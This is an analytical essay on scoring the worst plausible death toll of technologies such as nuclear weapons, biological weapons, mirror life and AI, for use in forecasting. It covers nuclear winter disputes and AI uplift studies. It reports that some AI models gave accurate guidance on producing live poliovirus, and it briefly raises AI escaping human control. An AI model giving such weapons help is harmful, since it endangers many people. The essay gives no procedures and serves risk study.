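# Scoring the worst harm advanced AI could do against nuclear and biological weapons

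## What a destructive ceiling is and why forecasters score it

Researchers forecasting the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often look to older technologies for guidance, especially nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Other writers look to the internet, aviation or genetic engineering. How much we can learn from these histories depends partly on how closely the older technology resembles AI, and technologies differ enormously in the damage they could do. A technology's destructive ceiling measures that damage as the most deaths it could plausibly cause in one connected episode, such as a war or an epidemic, regardless of how likely that episode is.

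The measure matters most to people who want numerical forecasts, such as the chance that governments will hold back from some dangerous kind of AI or the chance that AI will kill a million people. Advanced AI is too new to have much of a record, so forecasters count what happened with technologies such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and genetic engineering. These cases should probably not all count equally. The nuclear record may be the best guide there is if AI could kill billions, but it is a poor guide if AI at its worst could do about as much harm as the internet. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how dangerous each technology could be, including AI, before doing any arithmetic, and critics could object that this makes the exercise circular.

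Hatz found that authors often use the nuclear analogy in ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. They borrow its vocabulary for strategic rivalry, learn which policies would fail for AI, or cite the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. Estimating a probability from history requires a closer resemblance, because the cases must be similar enough to count together.

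### From past cases to a probability

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges the new case to resemble. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. Choosing the class is difficult. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) gives the example of a patient who asks a physician how likely an operation is to succeed. The physician can quote the overall success rate, but past patients differed from this one in age, weight and blood pressure, and had different surgeons. A class limited to patients exactly like her may be empty. The paper's other example is the chance of a war in the Middle East within a year, where even the definition of a case is unclear, including whether each year counts as one and whether biblical wars belong in the class.

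Technologies pose the same problem. The class of all inventions since 1900 is large but includes many irrelevant ones, such as the washing machine, and the narrower class of inventions that could kill a billion people has perhaps two members.

Coding offers a way between these extremes. To code a set of technologies is to give each one a value on some shared attributes, such as the cost of entry, the need for rare materials and the destructive ceiling, so that a forecaster can compare them. The forecaster can then keep every case and let the closer ones count for more:

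p = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ)

Here p is the estimated probability that the outcome will occur in the new case, and i indexes the past cases. The value yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred in case i and 0 if it did not. The distance between case i and the new case on the attributes is dᵢ, and wᵢ is the similarity weight, which sets how much case i counts. A past technology that matches AI on every attribute has distance 0 and weight 1. At distance 1 the weight is about 0.37, and at distance 3 it is about 0.05. To calculate the distance, Gilboa and colleagues take the gap between the two cases on each attribute, square it, multiply it by a number for that attribute's importance, add up the results and take the square root.

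The familiar methods are special cases of this formula. If every case has the same weight, p is the plain base rate. If exact matches have weight 1 and everything else has weight 0, p is the base rate within a strict reference class. A more principled argument for the formula comes from Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), who started from two requirements in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*. The order of the cases must not matter, and pooling two sets of cases must give a probability between those that each set gives alone. (If two doctors with separate records both think an operation is more likely to succeed than fail, pooling their records should not make failure look more likely.) For outcomes with at least three possible values, and under some technical conditions, they proved that only a similarity-weighted average meets both requirements. Gilboa and colleagues cite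 a parallel proof for yes-or-no outcomes. Billot, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2008) justify the exponential separately in *Axiomatization of an exponential similarity function*.

We still need to decide how important each attribute is. Gilboa and colleagues would estimate this from the data, by finding the importance numbers with which the formula best predicts each past case from the others. That is sensible with thousands of patients, but ten or fifteen technologies provide very little data for estimating the importance of half a dozen attributes, so in practice somebody will have to judge how important the destructive ceiling is.

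Some evidence from business suggests that the general approach works. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investments and found that forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few familiar analogies. In their second study, of film revenues, forecasts that took similarity into account beat regression models. But dangerous technologies are rarer than films, which come out every week, and their outcomes can take decades to appear, whereas studios know a film's revenue within months.

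Billot and colleagues intend the formula for large databases. They point out that with a single past case, it gives whatever happened in that case a probability of 1, which is absurd. Another weakness matters for AI because a weighted average can never leave the range of the outcomes it averages. Gilboa and colleagues imagine an event that happens 10% of the time when some attribute equals 1, 20% when it equals 2, and so on up to 40% at 4. Most people would guess 50% at 5, but the formula cannot give more than 40%. Likewise, if AI's ceiling is higher than that of every earlier technology, a forecaster who uses the formula will estimate it too low.

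Historical cases may also not be independent of one another. Gilboa and colleagues doubt that anyone can assign an objective probability to the next war, because each war changes the odds of the one after it. The history of technology is partly like this too. Hatz documents that proposals for governing AI already copy nuclear institutions, usually the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. To that extent, the nuclear case is helping to shape the AI case that forecasters want to use it to predict.

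### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People arguing about how dangerous a technology is often confuse four measures: the worst harm so far, the destructive ceiling, the expected harm and the probability of catastrophe. For nuclear weapons, these measures differ greatly.

The worst harm nuclear weapons have done so far was in the 1945 bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, their only use in war, which killed at most a few hundred thousand people. Their destructive ceiling, the worst harm they could do, is much higher, perhaps billions of deaths, because a war between large arsenals could also ruin harvests around the world. Expected harm is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The probability of catastrophe is the chance of an event that kills more than a stated number of people. Suppose, for illustration, that this threshold is a million deaths, that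 the chance of a nuclear war exceeding it is 1 in 200 each year, and that such a war would kill 200 million people on average. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5% a year, and the expected harm from such wars is a million deaths a year.

These quantities can also change independently. A better hotline between capitals might halve the chance of war, and so halve the last two figures, without changing the ceiling, while deep cuts in arsenals might lower the ceiling but leave war just as likely. The worst harm so far can also be far below the ceiling. Before Hiroshima, nobody had died in a nuclear attack. Someone who argues that AI cannot be classed with nuclear weapons because it has killed so few people is comparing the harm AI has done so far with the most harm nuclear weapons could do.

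Government risk planners routinely assess severity and likelihood separately. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government gives a future pandemic a "catastrophic" impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. It also rates a national power outage as catastrophic, but with a low likelihood.

### The ceiling score

The ceiling score expresses the destructive ceiling as a power of ten, so a score of 6 means a million deaths and a score of 9 means a billion. The worst harm so far from nuclear weapons would score between 5 and 6.

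Scoring by powers of ten suits the subject because the estimates are rough. If two experts disagree by a factor of two about the worst possible nuclear war, their scores differ by only 0.3, while a technology that could kill billions scores 6 points higher than one that could kill thousands. However, the scale loses detail at the top. With a little over 8 billion people alive, the highest possible score is about 9.9, and the death of half of humanity scores 9.6. That difference is the same as the one between one million deaths and two million, and anyone who cares about future generations will find it far too small.

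The score also counts only deaths within a single episode. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, but no single crash comes near that, so the car gets a low score. Economic ruin affects the score only if people die of it. In the UK, by contrast, assessors following the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* score several kinds of harm from 0 to 5, including economic cost, and combine the results into one impact score.

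For AI, the more serious omission is permanent disempowerment. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It might kill everyone, or it might leave everyone alive but permanently unable to decide anything important. Many people would regard the second outcome as one of the worst things that could happen, but it would add nothing to the ceiling score. A forecaster who thinks it is likely needs another attribute for it.

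Most of the dispute, though, is about the word "plausibly". Without it the score would be useless, because someone with enough imagination could get almost any technology to 9.9. Planners handle the same difficulty by using a "reasonable worst case". Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) requires officials responsible for a risk to describe a "challenging yet plausible" version of it, using material such as intelligence reports, datasets and historical precedent. This is meant to stop anyone from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The UK government's 2015 *National risk register of civil emergencies* excluded highly implausible scenarios before selecting a worst case. This approach works tolerably well for floods, which have a long record. Advanced AI has no comparable record, and some experts are most concerned about scenarios that others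 would exclude as highly implausible.

The word "plausible" also brings probability back into a measure that was supposed to exclude it, because calling a scenario plausible means that its probability is above some floor. People rarely say where their floor is. Two forecasters might agree completely that AI has a 1-in-20 chance of causing an episode with about a million deaths and a 1-in-500 chance of killing everybody, with nothing worth mentioning in between. If one treats anything below 1 in 100 as implausible and the other draws the line at 1 in 1,000, the first gives AI a 6 and the second gives it a 9.9. They will appear to disagree about AI by a factor of 8,000. A ceiling score is therefore hard to interpret without its floor, and two scores with different floors are not comparable.

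### A published coding

Vermeer (2024) coded four technologies on four attributes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND. "Dual use" here means that a technology has both civilian and military uses.

| Attribute | Genetic engineering | Nuclear technology | Encryption | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to security or safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
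| Dual use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to entry for developers | No | Yes | No | Falling over time |
| Physical assets that can be controlled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer wanted to draw lessons about governance rather than estimate probabilities, and describes the attributes as a subset that the historical examples happen to share. Still, the table is a good illustration of what a coarse score does.

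The table's first row comes closest to a destructive ceiling, but it allows only "yes" or "no", so genetic engineering and nuclear technology get the same value even though their dangers were very different. Vermeer coded genetic engineering as it stood around the Asilomar Conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on restrictions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and treated biological weapons as a separate subject. People feared at the time that modified microbes might escape and cause cancer, while the fear about nuclear technology was a war that would end civilisation. Vermeer grades the nuclear risks "very high" and those of genetic engineering "high" in the text, but the table leaves these grades out.

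Genetic engineering differs from nuclear technology in two rows, dual use and barriers. Encryption also differs in two, barriers and physical assets. The internet differs fully only in the risk row and partly in barriers. If all four rows count equally, the internet is the technology most like nuclear technology, which hardly anyone would accept. The obvious fix is to replace the risk row with a ceiling score, which would separate the two by several powers of ten.

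The table has no column for AI. Vermeer instead describes three possible futures and matches each to a precedent. Nuclear governance is a useful model if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes great resources to build and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The internet is a useful model if AI poses minimal risks. If AI is dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer suggests looking to genetic engineering and warns against repeating the history of encryption, where the US government tried to restrict the spread of software and largely failed. Vermeer also judged in 2024 that the catastrophic scenarios for AI lacked the detail and rigour of the nuclear ones, and left open whether experts would ever agree that the risks were so high. A forecaster who wants a base rate still has to assume an answer, because the formula requires a value for AI in every row.

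## How firm the nuclear and biological scores are

The ceiling scores of nuclear and biological weapons are unsettled too. The evidence supports anything from about 8 to 9.8 for nuclear weapons and from about 7 to 9.9 for biological weapons. The highest nuclear estimate means about 60 times as many deaths as the lowest, and the highest biological estimate means about 800 times as many as the lowest.

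### Direct deaths in a nuclear war

Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000, which gives a score of 5.0 to 5.3. The two bombs had yields of roughly 15 and 20 kilotons (a kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT). The nuclear states now hold thousands of weapons, many of them several times more powerful.

In 2022, climate, crop and fishery modellers led from Rutgers University published the best-known estimates for a modern nuclear war. In their largest scenario, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and four other countries. The explosions alone kill 360 million people, a score of 8.6, and radioactive fallout would add to that. Physicists understand blast and heat fairly well from weapons tests and from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the main uncertainty is how many weapons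 commanders would fire and at which targets.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, uses 2,000 warheads in its largest scenario. The review committee thought a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it, and it wanted future scenarios to include targets outside cities. It did not estimate deaths. But in another of the Rutgers team's scenarios, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons kill 164 million people in India and Pakistan, so a war with four times as many warheads would probably kill at least 100 million even if many of them fell outside cities. That keeps the score at 8 or above without counting deaths from famine.

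### From burning cities to famine

Scores above 9 depend on the famine that would follow the explosions. The bombs set cities on fire. Where there is plenty to burn and the wind is light, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, and its column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. It spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, so the ground cools and less rain falls. Scientists call this cooling nuclear winter when it is severe. Crops then fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

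The Rutgers team put six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, into a climate model instead of simulating the fires, then fed the resulting weather into models of crops and fisheries. With 5 million tonnes, farmland cooled by up to 1.5°C and the world's crops yielded 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes, the loss reached 50%. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cooled by up to 14.8°C, and crop calories fell by about 90% three to four years after the war. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5°C colder than now during the last ice age. Joshua Coupe, a climate scientist who separately simulated a large war, told Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, of a similar collapse, with about 75% less sunlight at the surface and 58% less rain.

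Converted into ceiling scores, the Rutgers team's death figures look like this:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine | Score, direct deaths only | Score, famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 8.0 | 9.2 |
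| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 8.6 | 9.7 |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. Famine causes at least nine in ten deaths in every row and adds about a point to the score, so the nuclear ceiling depends mainly on how many people are estimated to starve.

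The nuclear score also depends on how people would behave. The famine column gives the number of people without food at the end of the second year if international food trade stops and each country keeps as many of its own people alive as it can. The Rutgers team calculated that there would be enough food for everyone, even with 47 million tonnes of soot, if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. The same war and weather would then kill 164 million people instead of more than 2.5 billion, and the score would drop from 9.4 to 8.2. The team did not expect this to happen, pointing out that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world grew more than enough food.

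The team left out emergency foods such as seaweed, and farmers switching to hardier crops, which makes the famine figures too high. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which has the opposite effect. Their figures use the 2010 population. The same share of today's population would be about 6.5 billion people, which raises the top score to 9.8.

### Whether the soot would rise high enough

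Scientists disagree most about the step that the Rutgers team assumed. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) modelled the fires themselves. Jon Reisner works at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. His team simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke for the smallest war in the table, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for the weather to remove it. The climate changed only slightly and briefly, mainly around the Arctic, with no nuclear winter.

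According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), the two camps used the same climate model but disagree about how much soot goes into it and what kind of fire makes the soot. Alan Robock of Rutgers and colleagues objected that Reisner's team had put too little fuel in the simulated city, made the wind too strong, stopped the simulation too early, and ignored the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into cloud, which would push the smoke higher.

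Reisner's team answered in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). They ran new simulations with different fuel loads, said the simulated winds were light enough for a firestorm, and argued that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes early in a fire. They conceded that the effect of cloud formation needs more research. They also accepted that their simulated fire never became a firestorm, but thought a firestorm unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete.

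A third group, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, simulated individual smoke plumes from the same war for *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). According to ZME Science's summary, fires in dense urban areas would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while suburban fires would have little or no effect. This supports the Rutgers view that soot can rise high enough, given enough fuel. But the study does not independently test how much soot a burning city produces, because the group set that at 5 million tonnes per 100 fires to match earlier studies.

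Evidence from real fires has not settled the matter either. Smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 absorbed sunlight, warmed and rose high into the stratosphere, which the Rutgers team took as support for their models. Reisner's team also saw support for its view in large forest fires, because their lasting effects on climate have been small. But the Canadian and Australian wildfires lifted at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the smallest amount in the table.

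If Reisner's team are right about the war they studied, its score falls from 8.4 to 7.4. But the ceiling depends on the largest plausible war, which they did not simulate, and their point about concrete may not hold for cities with more timber. The table also shows that moderate errors in the soot estimate have little effect on the score. Cutting the estimate by a factor of nine, from 150 to 16 million tonnes, lowers the score only from 9.7 to 9.0. The score would fall well below 9 only if hardly any soot reached the stratosphere even after thousands of explosions, or if countries shared food.

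The National Academies committee did no modelling and did not choose between the camps. It concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step, and that the biggest gaps in knowledge are about the fires and their emissions and about how societies would respond. These two steps also affect the score most. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the committee wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That is good advice for most purposes, but a ceiling score has to describe the extreme case.

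Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes the split to where scientists work. Since the 1980s, those at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted them. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture. But an institution's motives are not evidence of how much soot a burning city would produce, and the Livermore result does not fit the pattern neatly. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

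For now, nuclear weapons should score between 8 and 8.6 if you think severe nuclear winter is too unlikely to count as plausible, and above 9 if you don't. I lean towards the higher scores, since Reisner's team themselves wrote that nobody can yet assess the probability of nuclear winter meaningfully. The choice matters for a forecast. Suppose AI scores 9.8 and matches nuclear technology on every other attribute, and each point of difference in the ceiling score adds 1 to the distance. Lowering the nuclear score from 9.8 to 8 then cuts the similarity weight of the nuclear case from 1 to about 0.17.

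### Attacks, pandemics and engineered diseases

Biological weapons have killed far fewer people than nuclear weapons. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) counts 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014. The only deaths in those 42 were the five caused by anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. Attacks by states have killed more people. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns before and during the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, which gives a score of 4.5.

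Natural diseases have killed many more. *For the Good of the Globe* gives a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, a score of 7.2. The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people, a score of 7.7. The plague of Justinian, in the sixth century, killed perhaps 25 million, which was over a tenth of humanity. Killing a tenth of humanity today would score 8.9, but medicine has improved since then, so that score is a rough guide at best.

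Using the natural pandemic of 1918 to estimate the worst that biological weapons could do assumes that somebody could make or obtain something equally bad and release it. That seems plausible enough to me for a state with a serious programme. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found at least one such programme active in most years of the twentieth century, but found no evidence that any state tried to build a weapon that could end humanity. Terrorists have so far lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe with biological weapons.

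Scores of 9 and above require a disease worse than any in the modern record. Some diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others reach nearly every community on Earth, but no existing disease does both. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that biotechnology could produce one that does. They cite one estimate that a modified pathogen escaping from a laboratory could kill up to a billion people. They also give sceptics' reasons to doubt that any disease could kill everyone: it would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat medical countermeasures, and evolution often involves a trade-off between deadliness and spread. Most of these are better arguments against extinction than against a billion deaths.

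### Extrapolating from small attacks to billions of deaths

With no biological catastrophe to count, Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried several ways of estimating the risk. One was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. They considered those answers highly subjective. Another used a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor:

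P(more than x deaths) = x^(−α)

The exponent α sets how quickly large events become rare. The estimate for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons uses an α of about 0.5, taken from earlier research, so an attack ten times as deadly is about three times as rare. The formula then gives a 0.000014 chance that an attack kills at least 5 billion people. Assuming one attack a year, the annual chance of such a catastrophe is about 1 in 70,000. The estimate also assumes that a tenth of those catastrophes would end in extinction. A similar calculation for wars uses an α of 0.41 and assumes that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the deadliest wars.

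Millett and Snyder-Beattie called this extrapolation "naive", and the result is very sensitive to the exponent. With an α of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the chance of an attack killing more than 5 billion people is nine times smaller, and with 0.4 it is nine times larger. A few dozen attacks, most of which killed nobody, don't provide enough data to estimate α that precisely. The largest attack they mention, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, injured or killed over a thousand people, most of whom survived, and used a chemical that does not spread from person to person. Extrapolating from that attack to 5 billion deaths means extending the curve by almost seven powers of ten and assuming that an epidemic follows the same pattern as a gas attack.

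The formula also sets no upper limit on deaths. It implies that nearly four-fifths of the attacks killing more than 5 billion people would kill more people than are alive today. A curve that bends down before that point would avoid this impossible result, but someone would have to choose where it bends.

A power law gives every size of attack some probability, so even a perfectly reliable one would not set a ceiling without a plausibility floor. With one attack a year and an α of 0.5, the chance over a century of an attack killing more than a million people is about 1 in 10. The chance is about 1 in 100 for 100 million people and about 1 in 1,000 for everyone alive. Biological weapons therefore score 6, 8 or 9.9 on the same curve, depending on the floor.

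Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought their models probably understated the danger, because historical data cannot capture a technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build. That may be right, but it means the case for a high biological score depends mainly on a judgement about future technology and little on the curve.

### Mirror life

Experts can also raise a ceiling by argument alone, as 38 of them did for biology in December 2024 when they published a warning about mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each of the main ones. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. It does not exist, and Stanford University (2024), where four of the 38 were researchers, described it as "not imminent".

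Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (2024), could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They estimated that the ability to create them was at least a decade away, and two members of the group, writing for Think Global Health, later gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Most of the group had begun as sceptics, and some had regarded making mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, which gives their warning some extra credence.

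Anyone who finds the mirror-organism scenario plausible has to score biology near the maximum of 9.9. The change came entirely from analysis, since nobody had built a mirror organism or been harmed by one. The first studies of nuclear winter similarly raised the estimate of the worst harm nuclear weapons could do, but that was in the 1980s, when the weapons had existed for almost forty years.

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders have responded to the warning by ruling out paying for work aimed at creating mirror life. In a RAND report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) treat the possible catastrophe as worse than any pandemic or widespread war and want governments to act before the first organism exists. John Glass, one of the 38, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror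 life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) repeats his remark in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* and notes how hard prevention is proving.

People can agree that nobody should build mirror cells without agreeing on how many people they would kill. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop at which one speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and that views differed on how dangerous mirror cells would be in natural environments. Another thought that natural barriers might stop researchers from ever making a self-replicating mirror organism. These were individual opinions, and the workshop did not try to reach a consensus.

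Because of mirror life, a forecaster also has to choose which date the score is for. Biological weapons might score an 8 based on what a state could build today and a 9.9 based on what it could build in thirty years. A score that mixes the two dates would be hard to compare with other scores. The forecaster has to make the same choice for AI.

### How AI is worse off

The worst possible harm is therefore disputed for nuclear and biological weapons as well as for AI. AI is easier to study in one way, because researchers can test existing systems but can't test a mirror bacterium or burn a city to measure the smoke. The nuclear evidence is still much the best of the three, because it is based on a count of warheads and well-developed climate models. The biological evidence is mostly extrapolation and expert judgement.

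The AI score is less firm mainly because experts don't agree on how the worst case would happen. Nuclear scientists agree on the sequence from explosion to famine but dispute the size of particular steps, so the National Academies committee could list measurements that would narrow the dispute, such as how much combustible material modern cities contain. Participants in the mirror-life workshop could also name useful research, including tests of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. But people who think AI could kill everyone and people who find the idea absurd would struggle to agree on a measurement that would settle the question.

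AI also has no historical event that rules out a low score, so a sceptic could give it a 4. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the number of warheads in the world make it very hard to score nuclear weapons below 8, and the 1918 pandemic shows that a disease can kill tens of millions. AI's range could easily cover six points, against about two for nuclear weapons and three for biological weapons. If AI's worst harm would come from helping people use nuclear or biological weapons, uncertainty about the worst those weapons could do also applies to AI.

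## Whether AI inherits the ceiling of the weapons it helps build

An AI system that never hurt anyone itself could still get a high ceiling score if it helped people build a weapon that did. The argument for scoring it that way has three premises:

1. Biological weapons have a destructive ceiling, B.
2. AI can supply whatever an attacker lacks to reach B.
3. A technology's ceiling includes the harm it makes possible.

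AI's ceiling is therefore at least B, which could be anywhere from 7 to 9.9. The same argument applies to nuclear weapons and any other hazard that AI might help someone use. It requires only that AI give effective help to someone who intends harm, not that AI ever act against people's wishes.

Whether the argument succeeds depends on which of two ceilings a forecaster means. AI's direct ceiling counts only the harm AI does itself, while its derived ceiling also counts harm from other weapons or hazards that AI makes available. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a book chapter on global catastrophic risks, makes much the same distinction between military AI as a risk in its own right and military AI as a contributor to other risks.

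Most technologies kill through some intermediate step, so scorers need a convention for separating the direct ceiling from the derived one. A convenient convention is to call harm derived when people are killed by another technology that would have its own ceiling score. Famine after a nuclear war then counts towards the direct ceiling of nuclear weapons, because the soot that causes it is not a separate technology. A pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen counts towards AI's derived ceiling, even if an AI system released the pathogen without human help.

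### What chemistry and electricity would inherit

If a technology inherits the ceiling of whatever it makes possible, then chemistry, electricity and computing all score at least as high as nuclear weapons. That is a strange result, even though the rule may seem natural for AI. Chemists extract the plutonium for nuclear weapons and make the explosives that set them off. The plants that enrich uranium run on electricity, and weapons designers have used computers since the 1940s.

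Those scores are useless for comparing cases, although they are defensible in the sense that a world without electricity would have no hydrogen bombs. Suppose AI scores 9, each point of difference adds 1 to the distance, and the technologies match on every other attribute. If electricity scores 2, its similarity weight is about 0.001, so its history hardly affects the forecast. If it inherits a score of 9, its weight is 1, and a forecaster estimating the chance that governments will forgo dangerous AI would have to give the spread of electric power as much weight as the history of nuclear weapons.

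Counting only direct harm restores the differences between scores but leaves out the harm AI could help people do. Suppose a chatbot gave anyone who asked reliable help with causing a pandemic. Its ceiling for direct harm would be no higher than that of a chatbot that only gave recipes, but governments would treat the two very differently.

A compromise is to count only harm that would have been out of reach without the technology. Let B₀ be the score of the worst biological attack that is plausible without AI, and B₁ the score of the worst that is plausible with it. AI then inherits the difference in deaths:

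inherited score = log₁₀(10^B₁ − 10^B₀)

If AI raises the death toll of the worst plausible attack from 100 million to a billion, it inherits the additional 900 million deaths, which gives it a score of 8.95. If the toll stays at 100 million, AI inherits none of those deaths and keeps its direct ceiling.

This rule also has to specify a date. Nobody could enrich uranium on a large scale today without electricity, so a forecaster who imagines the modern world without it still gives electricity the nuclear score. It is better to compare the worst plausible harm just before and just after a technology spread, keeping other technologies fixed. Electric power made little difference to the worst war that countries could fight in the 1880s. Electronic computers also made little difference at first, since scientists at Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs with mechanical calculators and punched-card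 machines.

The table applies the three rules to the same technologies. The scores below 5 are rough guesses for illustration.

| Technology | Direct harm only | All enabled harm | Only harm out of reach without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4 (a toxic leak in a city) | At least the nuclear score | 4 |
| Electricity | 2 (a fire in a large building) | At least the nuclear score | 2 |
| Computing | 2–3 (a software fault in an airliner) | At least the nuclear score | 2–3 |
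| Nuclear weapons | 8–9.8 | 8–9.8 | 8–9.8 |
| AI as an aid to biological attack | Low | At least B, so 7–9.9 | Up to 9.9 if AI raises B, otherwise low |

The rule in the last column seems best for comparing cases. It does not count the harm of nuclear weapons against electricity, and it can still give a high score to an AI system that makes a new kind of pandemic possible. However, it leaves out slow effects. Electricity contributed to nuclear weapons sixty years after the first power stations, and AI may likewise lead to a weapon that nobody has imagined. The rule also fails when either of two technologies could supply the missing step, because removing only one changes nothing, so neither inherits any harm.

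One AI developer already uses a baseline tied to a past year. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for novel biological weapons if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

### Beginners in the laboratory

A weapon's potential harm can be attributed to AI only if AI supplies something attackers lack. By early 2025, AI systems were beating biologists on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

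Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use.

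The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. But the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of it succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

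This result offers only limited reassurance. So few participants finished that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. But the participants had a fully stocked laboratory and simplified versions of some tasks, which an attacker would not have.

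Novices also had trouble using the information the models could provide. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. AI helped much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices limited the results.

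Some researchers think that practical skill is a smaller obstacle than safety assessments usually assume. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, give the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also found that all three of the 2024 models they tested gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus. They concluded that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

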